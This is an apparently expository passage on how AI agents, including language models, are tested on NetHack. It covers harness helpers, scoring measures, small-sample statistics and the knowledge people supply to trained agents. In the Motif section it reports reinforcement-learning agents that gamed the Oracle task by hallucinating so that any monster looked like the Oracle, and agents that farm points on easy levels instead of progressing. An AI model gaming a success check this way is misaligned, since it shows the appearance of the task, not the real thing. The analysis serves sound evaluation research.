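The castle tune shows how severe this limit can be. One guess takes about nine keypresses: two to choose and apply the instrument, one to decline improvising, five for the notes and one to confirm. A window of 16 observations therefore holds the results of at most two guesses. The tune has five notes, each one of seven, so there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible tunes. Each guess can produce at most 20 combinations of gear and tumbler sounds, so two guesses can produce at most 400. Even a perfect reasoner who remembered only those two results would have, on average, more than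 40 tunes left to choose from. With a notepad, the same reasoner could record every result and solve the puzzle.

Harnesses can also let a model write and run code, send several keys at once or call functions that play part of the game. Each of these reduces the number of decisions the model has to make. Sending ten moves at once saves time, while calling a function that explores the level means the model no longer chooses where to go.

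### A harness built for NetHack

In January 2026, Kenny described a much more generous harness, Glyphbox, in a post on the personal blog *Vaguely Aligned* about whether language models could play NetHack yet. Glyphbox gave the model a high-level interface to the game. *PRO-LONG* reports that Glyphbox's features included functions for pathfinding and automatic exploration, explicit notes, a sliding window of recent context and a way to leave out parts of the observations. With the pathfinding and exploration functions, a model could cross a level in one call, while *BALROG*'s official agent would have to choose each step.

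Kenny tried different models, and they struggled. Helpers such as pathfinding still leave a model with plenty to decide, since pathfinding only moves the hero to a square the model has chosen.

Even a deep run would have been weak evidence of understanding. The reinforcement-learning agents of Küttler and colleagues reached level 11 in their deepest run, although they knew no English and their monks averaged only level 5.4. A single deep run shows only that an agent and harness together can get that far. Finding out how often they do so would take many games with the same harness, and finding out why would take more games with a changed harness.

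### How helpers carry game knowledge

A helper function contains game knowledge when it applies a rule that the model would otherwise have to remember or discover. Even pathfinding depends on more than geometry, because a hero in NetHack can't walk diagonally through an open door. A correct pathfinder has this rule built in, so a model that uses it may never learn that the rule exists.

A function that lists hostile monsters gives the agent more information, because the letter on the map doesn't show whether a monster is hostile. Some species are peaceful towards heroes of certain races, and attacking a peaceful monster lowers the alignment record, one of the hidden numbers that prayer depends on. Without the function, a model has to suspect that some monsters are peaceful and check before attacking, but with it the model can attack everything on the list and appear to have understood the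 distinction.

Searching for hidden doors works in a similar way. A player at a dead end has to suspect that the level continues behind a wall, choose where to search, and keep searching, because a single search can fail. If the harness provides a function that repeatedly searches likely places, the agent doesn't have to do any of this itself. A model can also learn that hidden doors exist just by reading "search for hidden doors" in its list of tools.

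The same behaviour can therefore show learning in one agent but not in another. Küttler and colleagues were surprised that their trained agents learned to kick in locked doors reliably, because kicking is risky to try out and a hero who accidentally kicks a wall can die. A language model with a function for opening doors can get through one without having learned how. The trained agents also had some help, since kicking was one of the few commands available to them.

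Some helpers only match what the game already offers human players. NetHack's travel command walks the hero to a chosen place, and capital letters make the hero run until something interrupts, so a pathfinding function adds little. But NetHack has no command that explores a whole level, so automatic exploration gives the agent something human players don't have.

The original evaluation rules for NLE address part of this problem by requiring researchers to state which actions an agent could use and which action sequences they had hard-coded. The rules give engraving as an example. A harness that engraves "Elbereth" whenever the hero is in danger supplies both a spoiler and the decision of when to use it, so readers of the score need to know what the harness does.

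### How much helpers are worth

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of helpers. The researchers wrote CodeHack, a library of Python functions called skills, and gave language models 78 of them for NetHack. The skills include exploring, fighting at close range, picking up armour, leaving a shop and escaping in an emergency. Each skill presses the necessary keys and returns control when it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as the hero losing hit points.

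The comparison covered 14 models, none of which were trained on the task for the comparison. Some could use only single commands (primitives), some only skills, and some both. Cupiał and colleagues changed only the list of available actions and kept the game settings, observation format and prompt template the same. They measured results partly with *BALROG*'s progression score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the dungeon level and experience level reached. The table gives averages over the models.

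| Measure | Primitives | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression score | 0.69 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| In-game score | 83.9 | 291.0 | 318.3 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Compared with primitives, skills nearly tripled the progression score and cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the harness called the model about a fifth as often. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and 3% with primitives.

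Even the models restricted to primitives had help, because all three versions used the same underlying software, which stored the map, tracked the inventory and reported when an action had made no progress. The difference between 0.69 and 1.98 therefore measures only the effect of the skills, and the harness as a whole may have contributed more.

Giving a small model a library of skills written by people can raise its score about as much as training it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.12 with primitives and 1.59 with the skills, before any training. After 264 rounds of reinforcement learning with primitives, it scored 1.54. Qwen-3.5-4B did somewhat better with training, scoring 1.94 with primitives after the same number of rounds, compared with 1.49 from skills alone.

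Models that trained with skills also improved faster. Averaged over the two models, their gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times the gain with primitives. Part of this advantage is that they saw more of the game, because each round had a fixed number of decisions and one skill can cover many moves.

Cupiał and colleagues describe the skills as prior knowledge they supplied, and they did not set out to find how much of the game a model can work out alone. Their result is a reason to be careful when comparing studies, because if one team tests a model with primitives and another tests a second model with skills, one would expect a threefold difference in score from the harnesses alone.

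### When a poor interface hides ability

The version with the fewest helpers isn't necessarily the best test of a model's reasoning. A person who had to type the coordinates of every footstep would also play NetHack badly, and the result would be a poor measure of their intelligence.

The CodeHack experiments provide good evidence for this view. With skills, GPT-5 succeeded almost every time in MiniHack's corridor tasks, which mostly involve finding a way through rooms and passages. In a task about finding a wand and using it in combat, skills raised its success rate from 28% to 97%. The corridor tasks require little knowledge of NetHack, so GPT-5's trouble with primitives is better explained by the difficulty of carrying out a long series of small moves without a mistake.

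The models also differed more once they had skills. With primitives, nearly every model got stuck close to the entrance, so the test could barely distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Among the Llama models, skills multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 for the version with 3 billion parameters and by 3.0 for the version with 70 billion. Because the larger model gained more, the skill library alone can't explain the improvement.

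This doesn't settle how much of the score with skills is due to the model. A useful control would be a simple program that chooses skills at random or in a fixed order. If that program reached level 2 on average and a model reached level 3 with the same skills, only the difference could be credited to the model.

The effect also occurs outside NetHack. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on a set of unfamiliar games.

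Helpers can also get in the way, and a harness with only skills would have blocked GPT-5's solutions in two games. In one, the hero was in a closed vault and a guard demanded that he drop his gold, but the library had no skill for dropping gold. After several useless calls, GPT-5 switched to primitives, dropped the gold, walked out along the corridor and went back to automatic exploration. In the other game, the skill for ranged combat did nothing, so GPT-5 threw a javelin with primitives and then used a skill to pick up its weapons.

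When Cupiał and colleagues removed groups of skills from the library, Gemma-4-31B's performance generally fell less if it could still use primitives. Across the 14 models, agents with both skills and primitives achieved 95% of the progression score of agents with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost. Giving an agent both lets researchers see whether it notices that a tool has failed and finds another way, which is hard to observe when people have chosen all its tools in advance.

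A model can also write the tools itself. In January, Kenny was convinced that a language model would need a carefully handmade harness to win. But the agent that won in September, running on GPT-6 Astra, built its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read the code. The agent nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third.

A helper written by the agent counts as part of its performance, because the agent had to recognise the need, write the code and find out whether it worked. But the rule inside the helper can still come from outside the agent's own play. An agent with access to NetHack's source code can copy the exact conditions for a safe prayer into a function and call it for the rest of the game. Its prayers then look the same as those of an agent that worked out the conditions from its own failures.

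## How progress is scored, and how few games the scores rest on

Researchers have measured progress in NetHack in four main ways, and the choice can decide which of two agents looks better.

| Measure | What counts | How it can rise without bringing a win closer |
|---|---|---|
| In-game score | kills, depth, gold and identified objects | killing weak monsters on easy levels |
| Progression score | the share of human games that went on to win from the same depth or experience level | rushing downstairs unprepared |
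| Scout | map squares seen for the first time | mapping every corner of easy levels |
| Ascension | winning | it can't |

### In-game score

NetHack keeps a running score. In the version NLE uses, a hero earns 50 points for each dungeon level below the first, four for each experience point, one for each piece of gold gained, and small amounts for things like identifying an object. Levels below 20 earn further bonuses. According to Küttler and colleagues, killing monsters and going down stairs account for most of the score early on. One of their tourists died on dungeon level 5, still at experience level 1, with a score of 200, equal to the points for descending four levels.

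Agents can earn points for descending only until they reach the bottom of the dungeon, but they can earn points for killing indefinitely because new monsters keep appearing on every level. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* describes agents that respond to this by staying on the easy levels and collecting points there, since going deeper means risking death. Winning ends the game, and no more points can be earned after that, so an agent that maximised its score perfectly would never win.

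Two sets of games with the same character, a neutral human monk, show how far score and depth can diverge. *Katakomba* (2023), a collection of tools and data for training NetHack agents, uses recordings of a hand-written bot whose monks had a median score of 11,356 and died at a median level of 4. The monks that Küttler and colleagues trained averaged only 748 points, about one-fifteenth of the bot's median, but reached level 5.4 on average. The comparison is rough, because it sets medians against averages and a monk can die above the deepest level it has visited.

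Staying near the entrance can still be sensible, because a hero who gains levels and equipment there has a better chance further down. Küttler and colleagues describe how the scripted bot BotHack made black puddings multiply and killed them in large numbers, gaining experience and items that made the late game considerably easier. The DevTeam has since disabled this trick. Some expert players instead avoid killing, because a hero's experience level affects how dangerous new monsters are.

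The score is a poor measure of play even among games that end in victory. On the public server nethack.alt.org, winning scores for this generation of the game range from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions, and some experts try to win with as few points as possible. Küttler and colleagues knew about these problems but still recommended comparing agents by score, because they considered it a sensible measure of small improvements while winning was out of reach.

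### BALROG's progression score

*BALROG* replaced the in-game score with a measure based on human games. The games come from *Dungeons and Data*, a dataset that Hambro and colleagues published in 2022, with about 1.5 million human games from nethack.alt.org. For each game, the *BALROG* team recorded the dungeon levels and experience levels that the hero reached and whether the game ended in ascension. They then calculated two sets of probabilities:

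P(d) = games that reached dungeon level d and were won / all games that reached dungeon level d

Q(x) = games that reached experience level x and were won / all games that reached experience level x

An agent's progression score for a game is the higher of the two, as a percentage:

progression = 100 × max(P(d), Q(x))

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached, and x is its highest experience level. *BALROG* assigns a score of 0 to the starting point, which is level 1 on both scales, and 100 to ascension.

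The two scales reward different styles of play, and an agent needs to do well on only one of them. This is fairer than counting depth alone, since a careful player may spend a long time building up a hero before descending. But an agent can still raise its score by farming, because killing enough monsters near the entrance will eventually earn it experience levels.

In the best game in Kenny's tests in January 2026, the agent rushed to dungeon level 10 and scored 12.56%, which means that about one in eight of the human games that reached level 10 ended in ascension. The score is not the agent's own chance of winning, because most people who get that far have probably armed their hero along the way, and many know from spoilers what to expect further down.

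Suppose 1,000 human heroes reach level 10. Of these, 800 are well prepared and win 15.5% of the time, while 200 have rushed and win 1% of the time. Together they win 124 + 2 = 126 games, so everyone who reaches level 10 gets a score of 12.6%. But an agent that rushed there would have only about a 1% chance of winning, even if it played the rest of the game as well as the humans who rushed.

Taking the higher of the two probabilities makes the problem worse. A low experience level on dungeon level 10 is a clear sign that the hero isn't ready, but it doesn't affect the score because depth gives the higher probability. A table based on both depth and experience would fix this, though some combinations might occur in too few human games to give a reliable probability.

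Going deeper isn't always progress. The Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts near the top of the dungeon, end somewhere between levels 10 and 13. A hero who reaches the bottom of the Mines may have found useful things, but has to climb back up to continue towards the Amulet.

The progression score is still better than the in-game score for comparing early agents, because an agent can't raise it indefinitely by repeating one profitable action. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* calls it principled and useful for evaluation but too sparse to train on. The score changes only when the hero reaches a new depth or experience level, so a learning agent would go long stretches without feedback.

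### Newly seen squares

The same article favors the scout measure. Scout gives frequent feedback, and it is finite because each level has at most 21 × 79 = 1,659 squares. It also requires an agent to keep moving to new levels, since a fully explored level adds nothing more to the score.

The article argues that an agent with the highest possible scout score would have to explore the whole dungeon and enter the Astral Plane, where a bonus for ascension could lead it to finish the game. This is true of a perfect agent, but an ordinary one can reveal many squares by searching the first few levels thoroughly, and an agent that dies after mapping five levels can outscore one that went straight down ten. A player trying to win often has good reason to leave part of a level unexplored.

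Küttler and colleagues trained agents on both measures, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives averages for their basic agents, which received no extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Character and training goal | In-game score | Experience level | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk, score | 748 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Monk, scout | 372 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Tourist, score | 11 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
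| Tourist, scout | 105 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Monks trained to scout reached almost the same depth as monks trained to earn points, but had half the score. Küttler and colleagues attribute this to scouts avoiding fights. Tourists trained to scout earned nearly ten times as many points as tourists trained to earn points. A tourist is a weak fighter, so those trained to earn points may have found little to learn from, while exploring took the scouts down the stairs, which also earns points.

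The apparent size of an improvement also depends on the measure. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, skills multiplied the in-game score by 3.8 but the dungeon level by only 2.4.

### Ascension

The other measures are meant to approximate ascension, which an agent can't achieve within the rules without playing the whole game. But an agent that dies on the Astral Plane scores zero on this measure, the same as one that dies on the first level. Until a language-model agent won in September 2026, ascension could not have separated any of the language models on the leaderboard.

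One win is also a much lower standard than the one Küttler and colleagues set, which is ten ascensions in a row with random characters. If an agent wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of winning ten in a row is p¹⁰. An agent that wins a third of its games would do this about once in 59,000 attempts. An agent that wins 90% would still fail about two times out of three, and it would need a win rate of about 93% to have an even chance.

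### The BALROG leaderboard

*BALROG* accepts new results and updates its leaderboard weekly. According to *BALROG*, the headline figure is an average over all its game environments, so a model can rank highly while doing badly at NetHack. NetHack scores have their own column, where the best average in November 2024 was 1.57%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in language-model agents, includes several later results copied from the leaderboard in July 2026. *PRO-LONG* reports the best game of a newer entry, GPT-6 Astra.

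| Model | Date of the report | Games | Average progression ± standard error | Best game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | November 2024 | 5 | 1.57 ± 0.40 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2026 | 5 by default | 1.7 ± 0.2 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | July 2026 | 5 by default | 2.0 ± 0.5 | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | July 2026 | 5 by default | 2.6 ± 0.3 | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | July 2026 | 5 by default | 6.8 ± 3.2 | not given |
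| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 5 | not given | 20.61 |

The best average in the table rose about fourfold, from 1.57% to 6.8%. The highest score, 20.61%, comes from GPT-6 Astra's best single game, so comparing it with the 1.57% average would wrongly suggest a thirteenfold rise. GPT-6 Astra's average over five games could be anywhere from 4.1%, if the other four scored zero, to 20.61%, if all five scored the same.

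*BALROG* reports that the best single game of November 2024 was played by Gemini 1.5 Pro with image input, which reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. The game's score can be worked out from the model's average over five games, which was 0.48% with a standard error of 0.48%. Since scores can't be negative, the two figures are equal only if four of the five scores are zero, so the remaining game must have scored about 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%. GPT-6 Astra's best game scored between eight and nine times as high. But a best game can be misleading, since Gemini's average was less than a third of o1-preview's.

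Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking is also uncertain. Its average of 6.8% and standard error of 3.2 points could come from one game at 19.6% and four at 3.6%. With five games, a conventional 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from below zero to 15.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking's 2.6% is well inside that range, so these results don't show which model plays better.

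A small standard error can be just as misleading. Several models in *BALROG*'s first results have 0.00 ± 0.00 because they scored zero in all five games. A model with a one-in-three chance of scoring above zero in each game would still score five zeros 13% of the time.

### Reporting the best game

An agent's best game depends on how many games it played. If an event has probability p in each game, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent games is

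1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of reaching dungeon level 10 in any one game. Someone who reports the agent's best result from five games will report level 10 or deeper 41% of the time, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Someone who reports the same agent's best result from 37 games will do so 98% of the time.

In two published results, Kenny's 12.56% was the best of 37 games with GPT-5.2, and GPT-6 Astra's 20.61% was the best of five. Extra attempts therefore can't explain why the second score is higher. But both the model and the harness differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

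*PRO-LONG* measured how much picking the best run raises scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. With the same model and harness, the average score was 41.2% for a single run and 60.1% for the best of five independent runs of each game. The paper also reports best-of-five figures for NetHack. The researchers ran 15 series of five games with the model Kimi K3 and took the best game from each. These best games averaged 11.3%, and the highest scored 37.9%. The agent kept a log of earlier games in each series, so the five games were not independent, and part of the rise within a series may come from learning.

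An agent's best game can prove that the agent is able to reach level 10 or win by ascending. To find out how often it does either, a researcher needs the results of every game, including the failures.

### What three games can show

The agent that won in September did so on its third attempt, so its observed win rate is one in three. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 91% for its true win rate. The lower limit is 0.84% because an agent with that win rate would have only a 2.5% chance of winning at least one of three games. The upper limit is 90.6% because an agent with that rate would have the same chance of winning at most one.

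This calculation assumes that the number of games was fixed in advance. If the plan was to stop after the first win, the upper limit falls to 84% and the lower limit stays the same. Both versions also assume the same chance of winning in every game, which is doubtful for an agent that wrote its own tools and could improve them between games.

More games narrow the interval slowly. Ten wins in 30 games would give an interval from 17% to 53%, and 100 wins in 300 games would give one from 28% to 39%. Küttler and colleagues asked researchers to report the average over 1,000 games on new seeds, which would narrow the interval to about three percentage points either way.

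Running a thousand games is cheap with a small neural network but can be expensive with a language model. Based on the averages Cupiał and colleagues estimated, a thousand games would cost $4,350 with primitives and $590 with skills, and some models cost far more.

A few dozen games are enough to show a large difference. Cupiał and colleagues ran GPT-5 for 32 games with skills and 32 with primitives. It reached dungeon level 4 in 27 of the games with skills and one of the games with primitives. The 95% intervals for these rates are about 67% to 95% with skills and 0.1% to 16% with primitives, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

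### Characters and seeds

Scores vary between games partly because the characters differ. In *Katakomba*'s recordings, the same bot played every role, and its median score depended heavily on the role.

| Human character | Median score | Median level of death |
|---|---|---|
| Barbarian | 11,964 | 4 |
| Valkyrie | 11,402.5 | 4 |
| Monk | 11,356 | 4 |
| Tourist | 2,554.5 | 1 |
| Healer | 2,043 | 1 |

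The bot's median score as a barbarian was almost six times its median as a healer. Race matters too, as dwarvish valkyries had a median of only 8,652.5. An average over a few randomly chosen characters therefore depends partly on which characters were chosen. If the game picks each of the thirteen roles with equal probability, five games have a 27% chance of including no barbarian, valkyrie or monk.

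A researcher can remove this variation by always using the same role, but the result then applies only to that role, and scores still vary with the seed. The downward stairs may be next to the hero or behind a hidden door, and a dangerous monster may appear before the hero has any armour. In the last 1,000 games that Küttler and colleagues ran with the same monk character, the best score was 4,408, almost six times the average.

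Giving two agents the same seeds makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't give them the same luck throughout, since different actions soon lead to different random events. Repeated tests on one set of seeds can also favour changes that happen to suit those dungeons. For example, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite an agent's harness several times, and kept a new version only if its average improved on the same fixed seeds. If each version plays only a few games, some will pass this test by luck. Their rewritten harness averaged 1.57% on NetHack, and 1.85% after further training of the part that manages memory. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.44, so the difference of 0.28 could easily be chance.

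## What people supply to trained agents

A neural network with random weights contains no knowledge of NetHack, but a trained agent can benefit from people's knowledge as well as from its own play. People choose the agent's reward, its commands and any recordings it copies, and each of these can carry knowledge of the game.

### Learning from reward alone

The agents that Küttler and colleagues trained in 2020 come close to starting from a blank slate. Some of them received an exploration bonus through random network distillation, which works as follows:

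1. The researchers create a network with random weights and never train it. It turns each observation into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same observation always produces the same list.
2. A second network learns to predict these lists for the observations that the agent encounters.
3. The agent receives a bonus that grows with the second network's error, which is large when an observation is unlike earlier ones.
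4. As the agent keeps seeing similar observations, the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks.

The bonus contains no facts about NetHack and would work the same way in another game. It gives the agent a reason to enter an unexplored corridor before it has learned that reaching the stairs brings a reward. The table shows how often the agents reached the stairs in the staircase task, averaged over five training runs.

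| Character | Basic agent | With exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Monk | 77.3% | 90.8% |
| Valkyrie | 74.6% | 91.0% |
| Tourist | 50.4% | 56.9% |
| Wizard | 80.4% | 67.5% |

The novelty bonus helped three of the four characters and hurt the wizard. In the score task, it raised the monk's average only from 748 to 780 points. In the Oracle task, only one agent, a valkyrie, found the Oracle, and it did so by luck. Küttler and colleagues doubt that seeking novelty can take an agent much further. Almost everything in NetHack is new to the agent, and the bonus rewards new things whether or not they matter.

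In the score and scout tasks, the agents soon learned to avoid dying from rotten corpses, though no one had told them that old corpses are dangerous. Food poisoning became common again towards the end of training. The early improvement doesn't show that any agent had connected the danger with a corpse's age, because an agent can also avoid these deaths by leaving all corpses alone.

### What the commands and the reward give away

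The 2020 agents had about twenty commands instead of 93, which made some actions much easier to discover by chance. To kick a door, an agent must send the kick command and then the right direction. An agent pressing keys at random sends that pair about once in 400 tries (20 × 20) with the small set and once in 8,649 (93 × 93) with the full set, a roughly twentyfold difference.

The small set of commands also ruled out some discoveries. It didn't include prayer, so the agents could never learn when to pray. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) used a task with NLE's largest set of commands. Some of the agents trained by reward alone plateaued for a long time and then suddenly improved. Hambro and colleagues attribute such jumps to new behaviours, like kicking down locked doors or praying when starving.

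An agent's first prayer will usually work if it is starving, so it can learn from its own games to pray when starving without finding out that the prayer timeout exists. It would still not know that it needs to wait before praying again.

People can give an agent more specific advice through its rewards. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, gave an agent two sub-policies, one rewarded for raising the score and the other for regaining health. A controller, rewarded only for score, decided which one acted and for how many steps. The health reward amounts to telling the agent to look after its hit points, as any player would tell a beginner.

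Henaff and colleagues trained four versions for 30 billion steps each to separate the effect of this advice from the effect of the controller. Three did about equally well: an ordinary agent with only the score reward, an ordinary agent with the score and health rewards, and an agent with a controller but no health reward. The fourth, which had both the controller and the health reward, did better. An ordinary agent that always receives the health reward has a reason to avoid fights, whereas the controller can switch to healing when the hero needs it.

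A program can sometimes supply the advice instead of people. In another version, a program created extra rewards that rewarded each sub-policy for reaching situations that distinguished it from the others. In two small MiniHack tasks, this agent learned more slowly than the one with rewards chosen by people but eventually performed about as well.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) describes the best current agents trained without demonstrations or a language model. Their controller mixes five rewards instead of choosing one at a time. The main reward is the scout measure, and the others are for going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience. The controller can change the weight of each reward during the game, for instance to give eating more weight when the hero is hungry. The agents had the full set of commands and trained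 for 40 billion steps, about four times the number of screen changes in the 1.5 million human games that Hambro and colleagues collected.

Each extra reward reflects something a player knows. The reward for going up is the clearest example, because beginners might assume that progress always means going down. Sokoban, a side branch with puzzles, begins at an upward staircase, so an agent that always descends never enters it. The new agents found Sokoban about twice as often as the next best method. They learned when to go up, but the reward people gave them already reflected the knowledge that going up can be worthwhile.

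The agents also learned things that no one had rewarded directly, such as typing a number before a command, which lets the hero rest for a long time with only three keypresses.

Matthews and colleagues also tested whether the controller helps the agent plan further ahead. Reinforcement learning multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, and at γ = 0.9995 it counts for 61%. An agent whose controller used a γ close to 0.99 still beat an ordinary agent with γ = 0.9995, although the first agent's lower-level policy used 0.999. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the controller mainly improves exploration and that its benefit does not come from long-term reasoning.

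### Copying recorded games

Imitation learning can give an agent far more knowledge than a reward can. Hambro and colleagues' NetHack Learning Dataset contains two large collections of games for agents to imitate.

| | Human games | Bot games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Players | 48,454 | 1 |
| Screen changes | 9.9 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
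| Includes keypresses | no | yes |

The human games, which *BALROG* also uses for its progression score, date from 2009 to 2020. Most are short and end badly, but about 22,000, or 1.5%, end in ascension. The bot, AutoAscend, was written by hand and won the 2021 NetHack Challenge. It plays much more consistently than people do and would rank in the top 15% of the human players by average score, but its scores are far below those of winning games.

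Both collections can pass on out-of-band knowledge. For example, one of AutoAscend's routines chooses food that is safe to eat. A network that copies AutoAscend can learn to avoid dangerous food without ever being poisoned or given any text about food. If a bot followed the outdated rule of praying at one-seventh of maximum hit points, a network trained on its games would tend to copy that mistake too.

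The human games would be the better training data, but the recordings show only the screen, not the players' keypresses, so Hambro and colleagues had to guess them. They let an agent play at random and trained a network to infer the agent's keypresses from successive pairs of screens. They then used this network to label the human games and trained a second network to imitate the labelled moves.

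The second network averaged only 5.4 points. An agent playing at random sees almost nothing beyond the beginning of the game, so the labelling network had little chance to learn what keypresses look like later in the game. Reinforcement learning averaged 884 points with these labels and 868 without them, a difference well within the variation between training runs. This method extracted almost none of the knowledge in the dataset's thousands of complete wins.

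The bot games include keypresses and were more useful. AutoAscend switches between eleven strategies, such as fighting, exploring and finding food. For *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, researchers changed the bot's code to also record which strategy produced each keypress, then had it play about 110,000 new games. Their network first predicts the current strategy, then uses a separate component for that strategy to choose the key.

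The table compares the two studies, both of which used randomly chosen characters. The last column shows each average divided by the bot's average in the same study.

| Study | Training | Mean score | Share of the bot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hambro and colleagues | reward only | 868 | 9% |
| Hambro and colleagues | copying only | 554 | 5% |
| Hambro and colleagues | copying and reward | 1,282 | 13% |
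| *NetHack is Hard to Hack* | copying only | 658 | 8% |
| *NetHack is Hard to Hack* | copying with strategy labels | 931 | 11% |
| *NetHack is Hard to Hack* | copying with a transformer added | 1,318 | 15% |
| *NetHack is Hard to Hack* | copying with strategy labels, and reward | 1,551 | 18% |

The strategy labels raised the score of the basic network by about 40%. A control network with more parameters but no labels did not improve, so the gain came from the labels. The labels also add human knowledge, because AutoAscend's programmers decided which strategies a good player needs. They did not help the transformer, the type of network used in language models. With labels, its score from copying alone fell to 1,151.

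More data and larger networks did not close the gap to the bot. When the researchers increased the number of games from 10 to 100,000, the average score levelled off at around 1,000. A transformer version with 99 million parameters did worse than one with 51 million.

One likely reason is that the network receives the bot's screen but not its memory. AutoAscend keeps track of what it has encountered, and its next move can depend on something that happened hundreds of turns earlier. From the screen alone, the bot may seem to choose different moves in the same situation. The network also makes mistakes the bot would not have made, which lead to situations the recordings don't cover. Reinforcement learning can help with those situations because the agent learns from the results of its own mistakes.

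The agent that scored 1,551 points hardly explored the dungeon. In the best of its six training runs, it survived for an average of 11,435 turns but reached an average dungeon level of 1.09, compared with 3.10 for AutoAscend. It had learned enough from AutoAscend and its own games to stay alive and collect points near the entrance, a small part of what the bot can do.

### A language model as the judge

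A language model can also pass on what it has read without playing the game. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to create a reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. The method, also called Motif, has three stages:

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, receives pairs of messages from earlier NetHack games. It summarises what it knows about NetHack, considers both messages and says which it prefers, if either.
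2. A small network learns to give each message a number r that agrees with these preferences. The probability that the model prefers message a to message b is eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾), so a message with a value of 2 beats one with a value of 0 about 88% of the time.
3. A new agent plays NetHack and receives these numbers as rewards. Low values count as zero, and a message earns less each time it reappears in the same game.

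Llama 2 ranked messages such as "The door opens." highly. An agent trained from scratch would have to open many doors before it could connect opening them with later rewards, but Motif rewards the agent as soon as it opens one. Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved higher game scores than agents trained directly on the score, and agents trained on both did better still.

Klissarov and colleagues included a few hints in their instructions to Llama 2, such as to kill monsters, collect gold and go down the dungeon. Without the hints, the agents still did well, though not as well as before, so most of the useful advice seems to have come from Llama 2's training text. Other instructions could steer the agents. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to prefer players who maximise their gold, the agents collected 106% more gold than with the instructions that had no hints.

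The finished agent plays without the language model and never sees text from a guide. A closed-book rule applied only during the test would therefore not cover the help the agent received in training.

Motif also led agents to an unplanned way of completing the Oracle task. Agents with both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, according to Klissarov and colleagues, while a later retelling in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives 40%. But the agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate. A hallucinating hero sees monsters as random other creatures. The agents then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle, and NLE counted the task as complete.

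No one had told the agents about this trick. It combines several hidden mechanics and takes thousands of turns, so it is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can discover a complicated sequence of actions through play. It also shows that a high success rate can be poor evidence of the ability a task is meant to test. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle.

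Motif's reward is still useful in newer systems. Henaff and colleagues added it to their agent, which has a controller, and reported the best result so far for this kind of reinforcement learning on NLE's score task.

### Language models trained on the game

A language model can also be the agent and keep learning from NetHack. In the main current example, Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with their library of 78 skills, which nearly tripled the progression scores of untrained models. The full training had two stages.

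In the first stage, a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, played 1,024 games with the skills, without any training on NetHack. The small models then learned to predict its choices in one pass through the data. In the second stage, the small models played the game themselves and received the change in the in-game score as a reward. The results below are from 264 rounds of this reinforcement learning. The hero was always a human valkyrie, and each game lasted at most 5,000 steps.

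| Training, all with skills | Llama-3.1-8B: progression | Llama-3.1-8B: dungeon level | Qwen-3.5-4B: progression | Qwen-3.5-4B: dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 2.48 | 1.49 | 2.45 |
| Copying Gemma only | 3.49 | 4.58 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| Own play only | 3.45 | 4.85 | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Copying, then own play | 4.46 | 5.52 | 5.25 | 5.86 |

Gemma's progression score was 3.21, so both small models did at least as well as their teacher after copying about a thousand games. The networks that copied AutoAscend trained on a hundred times as many games but reached less than a fifth of its score. Gemma is easier to match because it plays much worse than AutoAscend. The small models also had an easier task, because they only had to copy Gemma's choice of skill, such as exploring, and the skill's code produced the keystrokes.

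Training also let a small model catch up with a much larger one. With the same skills but no training, GPT-5 had a progression score of 4.64, compared with 5.25 for the fully trained Qwen-3.5-4B. The standard errors are 0.38 and 0.49, so the two performed about equally well.

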